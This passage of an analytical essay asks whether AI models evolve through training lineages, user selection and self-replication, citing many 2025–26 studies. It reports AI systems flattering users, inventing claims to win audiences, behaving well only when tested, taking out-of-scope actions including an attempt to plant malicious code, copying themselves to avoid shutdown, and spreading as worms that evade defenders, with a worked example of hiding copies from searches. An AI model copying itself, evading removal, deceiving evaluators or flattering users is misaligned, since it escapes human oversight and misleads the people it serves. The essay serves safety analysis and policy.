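A version inherits most when its developer continues to train the old weights, because it starts as an exact copy and keeps whatever the new training doesn't change. A distilled model inherits only what it can learn from the old model's outputs. Traits can also pass between models unintentionally, because models now write a growing share of the text on the web, and developers collect that text to train later models.

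Experiments that Alex Cloud and colleagues published in 2025 showed that a model can pick up a trait from training data that never mentions it, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. Developers therefore can't rely on blocking an unwanted trait by keeping every mention of it out of the data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then train a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes comes to prefer cats.

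Cloud and colleagues proved that something like this must happen when teacher and student start from the same weights and the changes are small. A simplified version of the argument runs as follows. Let d be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights. On any given input, d alters the teacher's output by about Jd, where J is a table of how strongly each weight affects each part of the output. If the student trains to match the altered output, gradient descent moves its weights in the direction JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

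d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the input was about. A student that starts from different weights has a different J, and the guarantee disappears.

Experiments with unrelated models mostly fit this. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen model named the tiger 2.6% of the time after training on numbers from an OLMo model that favoured tigers, down from 8.4% before. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find transfer between different models, but it was weak. When teacher and student were copies of the same small Pythia model, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference than any comparison student, and their preference typically rose by 35 percentage points. When teacher and student had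 different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, the figures were 19% and less than one point.

So a company that builds each version from the last passes on more than it would by borrowing a rival's data, at least when the data are numbers. Earlier studies that Tang and colleagues cite found that ordinary prose can carry preferences between model families. Researchers also dispute how general the effect is. The title *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. Tang and colleagues got the effect while adjusting all the weights of a small model, so the title seems too strong, but nobody has shown how large the effect is in the training of leading models.

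### Ten generations of owls

Cumulative selection requires inheritance over more than one generation. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that research on subliminal learning had covered only a single step, and calls for work on whether traits survive repeated distillation. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). They trained three copies of a Qwen model to prefer owls, had each produce number sequences, and deleted every output that contained anything except digits and punctuation. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on what remained, and repeated this for ten generations.

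The teachers named the owl in all of their answers. Their first students did so in 56% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21%. The untrained model never did in 300 attempts. After the first generation of students, the rate fell by about a tenth with each generation. These three chains may be better than average at passing on traits, because the researchers chose two of the teachers for how much of their output passed the filter. Another teacher mostly wrote words instead of numbers, so few of its outputs passed, and its students didn't inherit the preference.

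A loss of 10% a generation limits what selection can do. The resource-gathering rule gives its carriers 1.2 copies for every 1.0 that other agents leave. If a tenth of the carriers' copies lose the rule, it spreads only until 40% of the population has it, when the losses cancel the advantage. With an advantage below about 11%, it would die out. The comparison is loose, since the preference for owls faded within every student and didn't vanish from a tenth of them, but it suggests that inheritance this imperfect could sustain only strongly favoured traits.

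The experiment also involved no selection, because nobody rewarded the student models for liking owls. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested what happens with and without a consistent push. They gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and trained each generation on its predecessor's writing. When each generation started again from the original model, the trait usually held steady or faded. In one set of 270 trials, it grew stronger in only 12. Growth was also fragile, and in one case adding two examples at the start made the trait fade instead. Models that did become much more optimistic sometimes answered in strings of lucky emojis.

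When the researchers instead kept training the same weights and added a preference for the latest version, traits grew reliably from cycle to cycle, in some runs to an extreme, while the answers stayed fairly coherent. In each cycle they showed the model pairs of answers, one from its latest version and one from the original, and trained it to favour the latest, imitating users who always like the newest model best. The growth almost always disappeared when they went back to the original weights before each cycle.

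The experiment used small models and small datasets, but it separates the two ingredients of cumulative selection quite well. Imitation alone mostly preserved or lost a trait, while building one up required a steady preference acting on inherited weights. Roe and colleagues therefore suggest that developers limit how many rounds of preference training they apply to the same weights.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

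Outside the laboratory, the largest record of inheritance between models is on Hugging Face, where anyone can download a published model, alter it and upload the result. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models there and drew family trees from the stated links between parent models and the models made from them. One IBM model has 146 descendants over five generations, though only two of its eighteen children had children. The deepest trees reach nearly 40 generations.

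The researchers measured how alike two models were by comparing the labels on their pages, which describe things such as licence, languages and task. They counted shared terms and gave rare ones more weight. Models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs. But two models made from the same parent were more alike than either was like the parent. If each had changed at random, the siblings would differ more from each other than from the parent, so they must have tended to change in the same direction.

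Laufer and colleagues call this directional change "drift", although genetic drift in biology has no direction. The licence changed in 15% of about 320,000 parent–child pairs, and 84% of those changes fit a single ordering that runs broadly from restrictive, commercial licences to permissive ones. Many children dropped the terms their parents' licences had imposed. Models that supported many languages had children that supported fewer, usually including English. Documentation shrank by about half from parent to child, and about 30% of derived models had documentation labelled as automatically generated.

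In the Price equation, a change between parent and child belongs to the transmission term, so these comparisons don't show that the market selects for openness and English. Selection for permissive licences would mean that models with those licences leave more descendants because of them, which the comparisons don't test. Shared habits and software could produce the same pattern, since a tool that fills in the page for every new model will make siblings look alike.

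Labels are also a poor guide to behaviour, because a person can change a model's licence by typing one line without changing how the model behaves. If the licence changes with a probability of 15% at each step, only about half of all models have kept it throughout after four generations, which weakens any selection that acts on licences. But the weights may well pass on behaviour far more faithfully than the labels suggest, and over 40 generations that would amount to substantial inheritance.

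### Users who like to be flattered

Customers' influence on AI systems is easiest to see in an update that went wrong. OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, a model that millions of people used through ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

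Users' approval had helped this version both in training and before release. In training, OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In a passage that Willison highlights, the company explained that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but may together have led the model to flatter users. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's admission that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a sample of users. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some of the company's testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but that the users' favourable reactions persuaded OpenAI to launch it.

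A small change in the weight of each signal can reverse what training favours. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. If user ratings make up a tenth of the reward and the main signal the rest, the honest answer scores higher overall, at 0.95 to 0.81. If ratings make up four tenths, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.84 to 0.80. The two score the same when ratings make up a third. This can happen even if nobody wants a flattering model and each user sincerely rewards the answer that seemed more helpful.

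In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. This is a familiar weakness of selection, which acts on whatever counts as success at the time. Boudry considers sycophancy a side effect of domestication, since companies, regulators and consumers all push for AI systems that are obedient and helpful. He is right that a system that flatters people is not like a dangerous wild animal. But a system that people enjoy agreeing with can influence what they believe and do, which is a form of power even if the system doesn't use it deliberately.

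The withdrawal is evidence on the other side, because users complained quickly and OpenAI removed the version before it could become the basis of much else. But that version's flattery was blatant enough for users to notice and mock. Slightly milder flattery would have earned many of the same thumbs-up and fewer complaints. Roe and colleagues call sycophancy a natural candidate for growth over repeated updates because users may keep preferring agreeable answers.

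### Competing for sales, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a developer trains a model directly on an audience's choices. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each of the 1,024 items in a task, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini using short biographies, chose between them.

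In one method, the researchers trained the model on the winning message and the reasoning that led to it, and discarded the losing message. A second method, which they call text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of the messages. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

The gains were modest. Trained models won between 50.1% and 57.5% of contests against their untrained originals, depending on the task and method. Human raters also preferred Llama's sales pitches from after training to those from before it in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, almost exactly the rate among simulated customers.

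Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for misconduct. The table gives the share it flagged before training and after training with text feedback.

| Misconduct | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| False claims in campaign messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
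| False claims in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. In one sales pitch, the trained model invented a silicone case for a watch whose description never mentioned silicone. In one post, it reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the article said at least 78.

El and Zou mostly report these changes as relative increases, which makes them sound larger. False claims in Qwen's posts rose by 189%, from 1.7% to 4.8%. The 40% rise in misleading pitches from the same model amounts to about four more pitches in 1,024. The results also depend on the audience. When the researchers described the simulated people by traits such as age and income instead of biographies, populism still rose by 19% on average and misleading pitches by 18%, but false campaign claims didn't rise on average and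 encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

It is harder to tell whether the deception won the customers. Qwen's pitches became more misleading while winning barely more than half of their contests, and Llama's posts became more popular while containing fewer falsehoods. Training that favours vivid, specific writing might produce invented details as a by-product, even if the inventions attract nobody. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen messages would help to separate these effects. The audience clearly did favour persuasiveness, which is useful for securing money, votes and attention, at least for whoever runs the model.

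Boudry argues that a properly Darwinian story would need deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass on their deceptiveness. *Moloch's Bargain* covers one round of training, so it provides little evidence about accumulation over generations. But one round can contain a lot of selection. Each choice between two messages supplies at most one bit of information, so the audience's choices could supply up to 1,024 bits in a single run. Picking the best of eight billion firms would supply about 33 bits. Many of the audience's choices will have been redundant, and the model can't have retained all the information, but customers whose choices feed into training have far more influence than customers who can only drive a firm out of business.

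Developers can limit that influence. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the company's safeguards rejected the election task. The researchers found no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention on social media.

### Passing inspection

Before release, developers test a model and often retrain it if they dislike what they find. Mallen and Shlegeris point out in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that cheating may earn a model more reward in training, but a model that cheats in front of testers may never reach customers. Ideally, only the behaviour developers want survives both training and testing.

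A model with the goal of being released may behave well during inspection to achieve it. If testers can't recognise such models, they may be more likely to release them. Even if a model has no such goal, developers may teach it to behave well specifically in tests, or to detect when it is being tested, if they keep adjusting its training until the test results look right. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

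The owl experiment shows that a trait can pass through ten generations of models and still be missed by a test that differs from the training by one line. Vo and colleagues trained every generation with Qwen's standard opening instruction in place. When they left it out, the tenth-generation students didn't mention owls in any of 180 answers, but their internal activity still showed a shift in the direction of the original teachers' shift. When the researchers added the students' shift to an untouched copy of the model, it named owls in about 19% of answers, also without the standard instruction. A preference for owls is harmless, and these students weren't hiding it.

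Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, are harder to interpret. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (April 2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude models often refused to help, which gave them fewer chances to do harm.

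The institute's cybersecurity tests that summer went less well. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, counts 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that the researchers had deliberately provided internet access and switched off the cyber safeguards. They weren't sure when the model understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario.

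The same uncertainty affects any comparison between an old version and a new one. If the new version attacks less often in tests, the retraining may have worked, or it may have produced a model that recognises tests more often. Suppose an older model recognises a test in 10% of runs, never attacks when it does, and attacks in 30% of the other runs. Testers will see attacks in 27% of all runs. If a newer model recognises the test in 70% of runs but otherwise behaves the same, they will see attacks in 9%. The rate falls by two thirds, although the newer model is just as likely to attack when it doesn't identify the situation as a test.

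### Counting the generations

AI systems have gone through far fewer versions than the thousands of generations that Boudry thinks blind selection would need to produce a drive for dominance. The table compares several lineages with the 768 generations that a gene with a 3% advantage takes to spread in Yudkowsky's example.

| Lineage | Generations a year | Time for 768 generations |
|---|---|---|
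| Lenski's bacteria | about 2,400 | 4 months |
| Deepest family tree on Hugging Face, if it took five years to grow | 8 | 96 years |
| Commercial models, one version every three months | 4 | 192 years |
| Commercial models, one version a year | 1 | 768 years |

ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. In the four years since, a line of commercial models with one to four new generations a year has had 4 to 16 generations, fewer than Lenski's bacteria go through in three days. If complicated machinery for gaining power could evolve only through natural selection among whole versions, it has not had time to do so.

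But bacteria need so many generations partly because useful mutations occur by chance, while retraining changes a model in a chosen direction every time. In the experiments by Roe and colleagues, a steady preference changed some traits a lot within a handful of cycles. If a trait takes four cycles to become strong, quarterly updates can produce it in a year. A more elaborate habit that required five such changes, one after another, would take five years, which is slow for the industry but extremely fast for evolution.

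The more serious obstacle is that selection has to keep favouring the same trait for all that time. OpenAI rejected its flattering model within three days. Selection will rarely favour a trait for five uninterrupted years if people notice and dislike it. It probably will favour persistence on long tasks and skill at persuading people for that long, because nearly every developer and customer wants them. Both traits are also useful for gaining power.

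## Whether AI systems can copy themselves and pass on differences

Developers and customers can select among AI models because people decide which models get copied. An AI system that copied itself would take that decision away from them. Several groups have tested whether current systems can copy themselves, but discussions of the results often conflate three different things.

*Copying* means that a system sets up another working instance of itself. *Heritable variation* means that instances differ in ways that affect how many copies they leave, and that their copies resemble them in those ways. *Uncontrolled copying* means that copying continues despite people's efforts to stop it. The ecosystem scenario requires all three. Evolution requires heritable variation, so a frozen model that made a million exact copies of itself could do great damage without evolving. Evolution without a breeder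 also requires uncontrolled copying. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine have heritable variation, but the people running it can end the experiment by switching off a computer.

### Tests of copying

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) split copying into parts, such as obtaining computing power, getting hold of a model's weights and keeping a copy running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. That is a lenient standard, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. RepliBench also tested the parts separately, so its results don't show how often a model could complete the whole process. A system with a 50% chance at each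 of four stages would complete all four about 6% of the time.

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) told 32 AI systems to set up a separate, working copy of themselves on a machine they already had access to, and gave each system ten trials. Eleven systems succeeded at least once, which shows that some AI systems can copy themselves. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer, to 70% for one with 123 billion. These rates are rough because each system had only ten trials, and a single success is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

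In a separate scenario, a system working on an unrelated task learned that people meant to shut it down, and copied itself first. Müller and colleagues cite the study as evidence of self-replication without explicit prompting, but only this scenario fits that description, because the 11 successes out of 32 came from direct instructions.

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models copy themselves without being told to. They put 21 models in charge of an online service, with tasks such as keeping its responses fast as demand rose, which the models could do by starting more copies. Over half of the models tended to start too many. In ten trials of one task, Qwen 2.5 72B started 66 copies and exceeded the requirement every time, while Claude Sonnet 4 started 20 and never exceeded it. When the instructions forbade using more of the system's resources,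 OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in 20% of trials, down from 90%, but a version of Qwen3 32B still did so in 90%.

These models used an ordinary command for adding copies of a service on computers the operators controlled and could clear at any time. They may also have started too many copies through clumsy administration rather than a tendency to multiply. Air and colleagues note that the UK institute saw no model spontaneously try to replicate itself in its own evaluations, although measured ability to do so rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

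In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research set a harder task. The AI agent had to break into another computer and then install a model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered questions.

| Model | Success rate, leaving out refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
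| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

The highest figure measures how often a model installed another model's weights, because Claude and GPT models have no access to their own and installed Qwen's instead. Only the Qwen models copied themselves, and they did so less often. Their refusals offer little protection, because they were inconsistent and describing the task differently could get round them.

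The copies could also make copies. When Air and colleagues started from a copy of Qwen3.5-122B, that copy replicated in 9% of attempts, and the next generation did so in 6%. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, after a single instruction and no further human help, before the researchers stopped it. The models copied themselves over several generations, but this was not yet uncontrolled copying. Each target had one simple weakness and no defences, and the researchers had told the agent where to find it.

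### From copying to spreading

A population of copies grows only if each copy leaves on average more than one successor before someone removes it. At a success rate of 6%, a copy needs about 17 attempts to replace itself. Air and colleagues report that copying takes 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. A copy that tried once an hour for ten days would make 240 attempts and leave about 14 successors.

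That calculation assumes 240 suitable targets, all as vulnerable as the ones in the test. Air and colleagues think finding computers that are powerful enough, reachable and poorly defended would probably be the main obstacle. If each copy found only ten such computers, it would leave 0.6 successors on average and the line would die out.

Researchers have since tested a larger network. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that uses a language model to devise a different attack for each target. A worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine. An ordinary worm relies on weaknesses its author chose in advance, so machine owners can stop it by repairing them. The AI worm also runs its model on the machines it infects, so no AI company can stop it by closing an account. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM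 Agent Systems* (2026) reports fifteen week-long runs on an isolated network. On average, the worm copied itself to 20.4 of 33 machines, and its longest line of descent reached seven generations. It also exploited three weaknesses made public only after its model's training ended.

This is better evidence for sustained copying than Palisade's short chain. But the researchers had deliberately made the network vulnerable, and they didn't try to make the worm hard to detect, so we can't infer from these runs how it would fare against determined defenders.

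The latest tests concern cheap household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported for Anthropic in October, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, that small models may be only months from copying themselves across smart ovens and television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. The larger GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match them by the end of 2026 if progress continued at its usual rate.

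Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the simplified tests left out some security steps. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics objected that the experiments didn't show self-replication because the model in control ran somewhere else. If the critics are right about the set-up, this is a serious objection to calling the process copying, because removing the controlling model would stop the spread. It is less of an objection to the forecast, which was about what small models will soon be able to do.

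Zhou and Freeman expect such a population to take days to double. If it doubled every three days, it would grow from one copy to a million in about two months. It would grow by 26% a day, so defenders could hold it level by clearing 21% of the infected devices daily. Clearing devices would be hard when their owners never check them and their makers no longer update them.

### The cost of computing power

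AI systems need computing power to multiply, much as organisms need food. Air and colleagues put the rent of a machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour. At $1.50, a copy costs $36 a day. If each copy had to earn its own rent, the total demand for their work would limit the population. For example, if all the copies together could earn $1 million a day, that would cover the rent of about 27,800 of them. With more copies than that, the average copy would earn less than its rent.

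Guan and colleagues point out that once a worm runs on stolen computing power, the attacker pays nothing for each new infection. But the supply of machines worth stealing is finite, and moving the model takes time. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B fill about 119 gigabytes, which would take 13 hours to send over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second. A compressed model with 9 billion parameters might fill 4.5 gigabytes and take half an hour.

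For now, the cost of computing power offers more protection against the most capable systems than against smaller ones. A leading model may need specialised hardware, and it would also have to get its weights past its developer's security. Small models with published weights face neither obstacle, and they are improving quickly. Cost therefore limits how many copies can exist and which models can spread, but the number could still be large.

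### What the copies would inherit

None of these tests was designed to show heritable variation. In Palisade's chain, each copy received the same weights and instruction as the one before. The copies differed in how the agent had set up their files and software, but the next agent chose its own setup. Some agents downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead of copying the one they were running. If a parent had changed its weights, a copy made this way would not inherit the change, so selection could not build on it.

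A self-copying system could acquire heritable differences by training itself further, but training all of a model's weights by common methods takes roughly eight times as much memory as running it. Rewriting its own instructions, notes and tools takes far fewer resources, and it can send those files along with each copy. People could also supply variation by releasing many different versions. An advantageous version could then spread without mutation, at the speeds calculated for rare variants.

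*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* analyses how much faster a population adapts when its members can pass on what they learn. In its model, a copy chooses between two actions, and each cycle only one of them succeeds. Copies that chose it leave m successors each, and the others leave none. If an action succeeds with probability p and a share f of a lineage's copies choose it, the lineage's expected rate of growth per cycle, in logarithms, is

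log m + p × log f + (1 − p) × log(1 − f)

A lineage of AI copies split between two hiding places grows fastest in the long run when the share of copies in each place equals the share of cycles in which defenders don't search it. Suppose defenders search rented servers in 70% of cycles and home computers in the other 30%, and destroy every copy in the place they search. A lineage that hides entirely on home computers does best in most cycles, but it dies the first time defenders search there. A lineage that keeps 70% of its copies on home computers and the rest on rented servers always has survivors and has the highest long-run growth.

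The growth a lineage loses by choosing some other share is

p × log(p/f) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

which is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that can measure a pattern's influence inside a model. A lineage that splits its copies evenly loses about 0.082 per cycle, so after 20 cycles a well-adapted rival of the same initial size can be expected to be about five times as large.

If behaviour is fixed, adaptation can take arbitrarily long when the lineages that already behave well start out rare. Adaptation no longer depends on those lineages if copies learn and pass on what they have learned. If learning is effective enough, adaptation is even faster when agents also produce several variants of themselves and keep the best. Boudry's estimate that blind selection would need thousands of generations is therefore a poor guide to how long AI systems would take to adapt in the wild once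 they could copy themselves and pass on what they learn.

Agents that search among more variants reach the wrong behaviour sooner if they judge those variants by the wrong standard. In the model, natural selection can eventually correct this, though perhaps slowly, because it acts on real results. For self-copying AI, that correction would favour behaviour that leaves more copies, regardless of what people wanted.

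### Programs that evolved

*Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that the computer viruses of the 1980s copied themselves but didn't evolve. Steen Rasmussen then added mutation to Core War, a game in which programs fight over a computer's memory, but so many mutants were unstable that he couldn't do proper experiments. Tom Ray solved the problem in Tierra by giving each program an area of memory that others couldn't overwrite. Mutants then survived long enough for selection to act on them.

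Tierra rewarded only fast copying, so its programs grew shorter. Ray's original program had 80 instructions, and an early type of parasite had 45. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes an arms race between hosts and parasites, and programs that responded to such threats by starting to recombine their code, a primitive kind of sex.

Tierra is the clearest case of copying with heritable variation in computers, but Ray's programs could run only on a virtual computer he had written, so he never lost control of them. The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that free competition favours intelligence. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself more often than a model with over four times as many parameters, and needed half as many chips. Selection for copying might favour the smallest model that can still copy itself. Such a model could be a severe nuisance,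 but it might be less able to outwit people than the models that companies select for intelligence.

In 2024, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues showed that self-copying programs can arise from random code without anyone writing the first one. They filled a computer's memory with about 131,000 short strings of random code, then repeatedly joined two strings, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and separated the halves. Self-copying programs appeared within 16,000 rounds in about 40% of runs. None appeared in another simple programming language, although the researchers could write one by hand. Whether copying arises by accident therefore depends heavily on the environment. The strings' short length, only 64 bytes, also helped. A language model is billions of times bigger, so accidental copying is much more plausible for the short texts that pass between models than for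 the models themselves.

Spore.fun, a project that began in late 2024, used a public market to drive the evolution of AI agents. The agents issued cryptocurrency tokens and paid for computing power with the proceeds. Successful agents could produce offspring with altered traits, and unsuccessful ones shut down. They ran on secure hardware meant to prevent even their operators from interfering. This combination of copying, heritable variation and considerable independence makes Spore.fun more like an ecosystem than the Darwin Gödel Machine is. But people had written the rules of reproduction, and speculators decided which agents prospered. It is hard to tell whether an agent that attracted money had better traits or just better luck. If its traits didn't cause its success, inheriting them gives its offspring no advantage.

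### Personas and shared memories

Text can also spread without any model copying itself. In 2025 Adele Lopez, writing on LessWrong, described chatbot personas that seemed to pass from user to user, mostly among people using GPT-4o. The personas spoke mystically about spirals and recursion, and often persuaded users that they had awakened a conscious being. Some users posted texts they called seeds, which brought out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Others saved texts that could restore the persona in a new conversation.

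This is copying with human help, and it allows heritable variation because users can edit a seed and pass on the version that works best. It is uncertain whether selection has shaped the personas. Lopez gathered examples from public posts, where the personas that spread are easiest to find, and many chatbots might produce similar mystical talk independently because they share the same weights. A better test would change seeds at random and track which versions other people reuse.

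When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested, and the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. The protesters had many reasons, and most had probably never heard of a seed. Still, their campaign shows that if enough people become attached to an AI system, it can outlast a decision to withdraw it, even if it can't copy itself.

AI agents can pass text to each other more directly. Many keep files that they read each time they start, and they communicate through shared channels. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studies harmful text that spreads through such files without human help. Earlier worms of this type worked with only one kind of agent software. The paper looks for texts that work across several kinds and still work after an agent has summarised them. Surviving a summary matters for evolution as well as security, because summarising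 copies text poorly, and only text that survives it can accumulate improvements.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident passed useful notes to new agents in much this way. The notes could outlast the agents that wrote them, but OpenAI still owned most of the computers involved. People can clear a shared memory if they know where it is, so this kind of inheritance is much harder to control when agents with many different owners read the same files.

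### Antibiotics and computer viruses

If AI systems escape control, attempts to remove them might make the survivors harder to remove. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that any containment measure that isn't 100% effective will select for the ability to evade it, just as widespread antibiotic use promotes resistance.

Suppose a million ordinary copies and ten resistant ones all double in each cycle, and a defence then removes 90% of the ordinary copies and 20% of the resistant ones. The ordinary copies shrink to a fifth of their number each cycle, and after ten cycles probably none are left. The resistant ones multiply by 1.6 each cycle, reaching about 1,100 after ten cycles and 1.3 million after 25. The population would collapse and then recover, made up of copies that the defence mostly fails to remove.

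Imperfect containment can succeed, but it fails if resistant variants exist and still leave more than one successor each on average. With the same numbers, the defence would eliminate the copies in about ten cycles if copying were exact and none of them were resistant. It would also succeed if it removed more than half of the resistant copies in each cycle. Smallpox vaccination never reached everyone, but it eliminated the disease because each case eventually infected fewer than one other person on average.

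AI systems might produce resistant variants faster than bacteria do. Bacteria depend on random mutations or genes acquired from elsewhere, while an AI agent could work out why defenders had found other copies and change its own files accordingly. But defenders can also study a captured copy and change their method, whereas an antibiotic doesn't change in response to bacteria.

Boudry accepts the comparison with antibiotics and thinks feral AI would be very hard to eradicate, but he doesn't expect either side to win permanently. He bases this on the record of computer viruses. A new virus may have a temporary advantage, and some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection, but defenders have always caught up before every computer was infected, and decades of computer viruses have produced no truly catastrophic outcome. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

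The history of computer viruses is reassuring because it shows how quickly people can organise a defence. In 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals and infected hundreds of thousands of computers, but it was largely over within days. This history is less useful as evidence about evolution, because people wrote nearly all the improvements in viruses. Defenders could also repair the one weakness that WannaCry relied on, whereas the worm that Guan and colleagues built looks for a different weakness in each machine. Boudry's parallel would be stronger if defenders had beaten malicious programs that learned from failure and passed on what they learned.

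He allows one route to catastrophe, in which a feral AI system with a slight advantage improves itself too quickly for anyone to respond. He thinks this is very unlikely because nothing similar happens elsewhere in evolution. But a footnote mentions one exception, the human hunters who drove several large animal species to extinction, and he says they were far more intelligent than their prey. He expects tame AI to prevent such a mismatch. That depends on the tame systems being at least as capable as the feral ones, and on people having given them enough access to fight back. The companies that have the best models guard the weights, so defenders currently have an advantage.

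Boudry also rejects the warning by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry of a "Wuhan moment", an escape with worldwide consequences, because the virus that caused Covid-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, whereas AI systems have always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues reply that AI may only be at the first steps, and that their comparison was meant to show that people knew the routes by which new diseases could emerge and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Boudry's point makes it less likely that a newly escaped AI system would be well adapted to the wild, but the system would still have everything it had learned in training, including how to find and exploit weaknesses in computers.

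A reader of Boudry's essay offered another reason for hope, which is that AI systems that went feral might keep much of their training. The reader compared them to feral dogs, which may be more aggressive than pets but still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because people bred their ancestors to be friendly. The training could last for some time if copying were exact. But anyone can remove a published model's safety training before letting it loose, and if copies varied and passed on their differences, friendliness would last only as long as it didn't reduce the number of copies.

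### Thresholds for evolvability

Regulators could watch for the missing conditions for selection before AI systems meet them all. Rana and Singh want regulators to ask whether a system can become a lineage, as well as how capable it is. Most current rules concern a model's intended use, abilities and security. A regulator could check all three and still miss the point at which a single system becomes a population of agents that persist, change and compete.

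Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a system in which an AI agent revises its instructions, skills and memory while it works. The system can combine these revisions with updates to the model. It therefore has variation and inheritance without self-copying. Deception would matter more in such systems because a deceptive variant could persist and combine with others.

They would set further conditions for releasing powerful agents, besides their five properties of evolvability, records of descent and ban on acquiring cloud computers. An agent couldn't deploy itself without supervision. Every variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. Agents would run in sandboxes, and an independent system would log their riskiest actions. Developers would have to show, in tests fixed in advance, that they could still shut an agent down in unfamiliar conditions.

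These conditions would be more demanding than some companies' current rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

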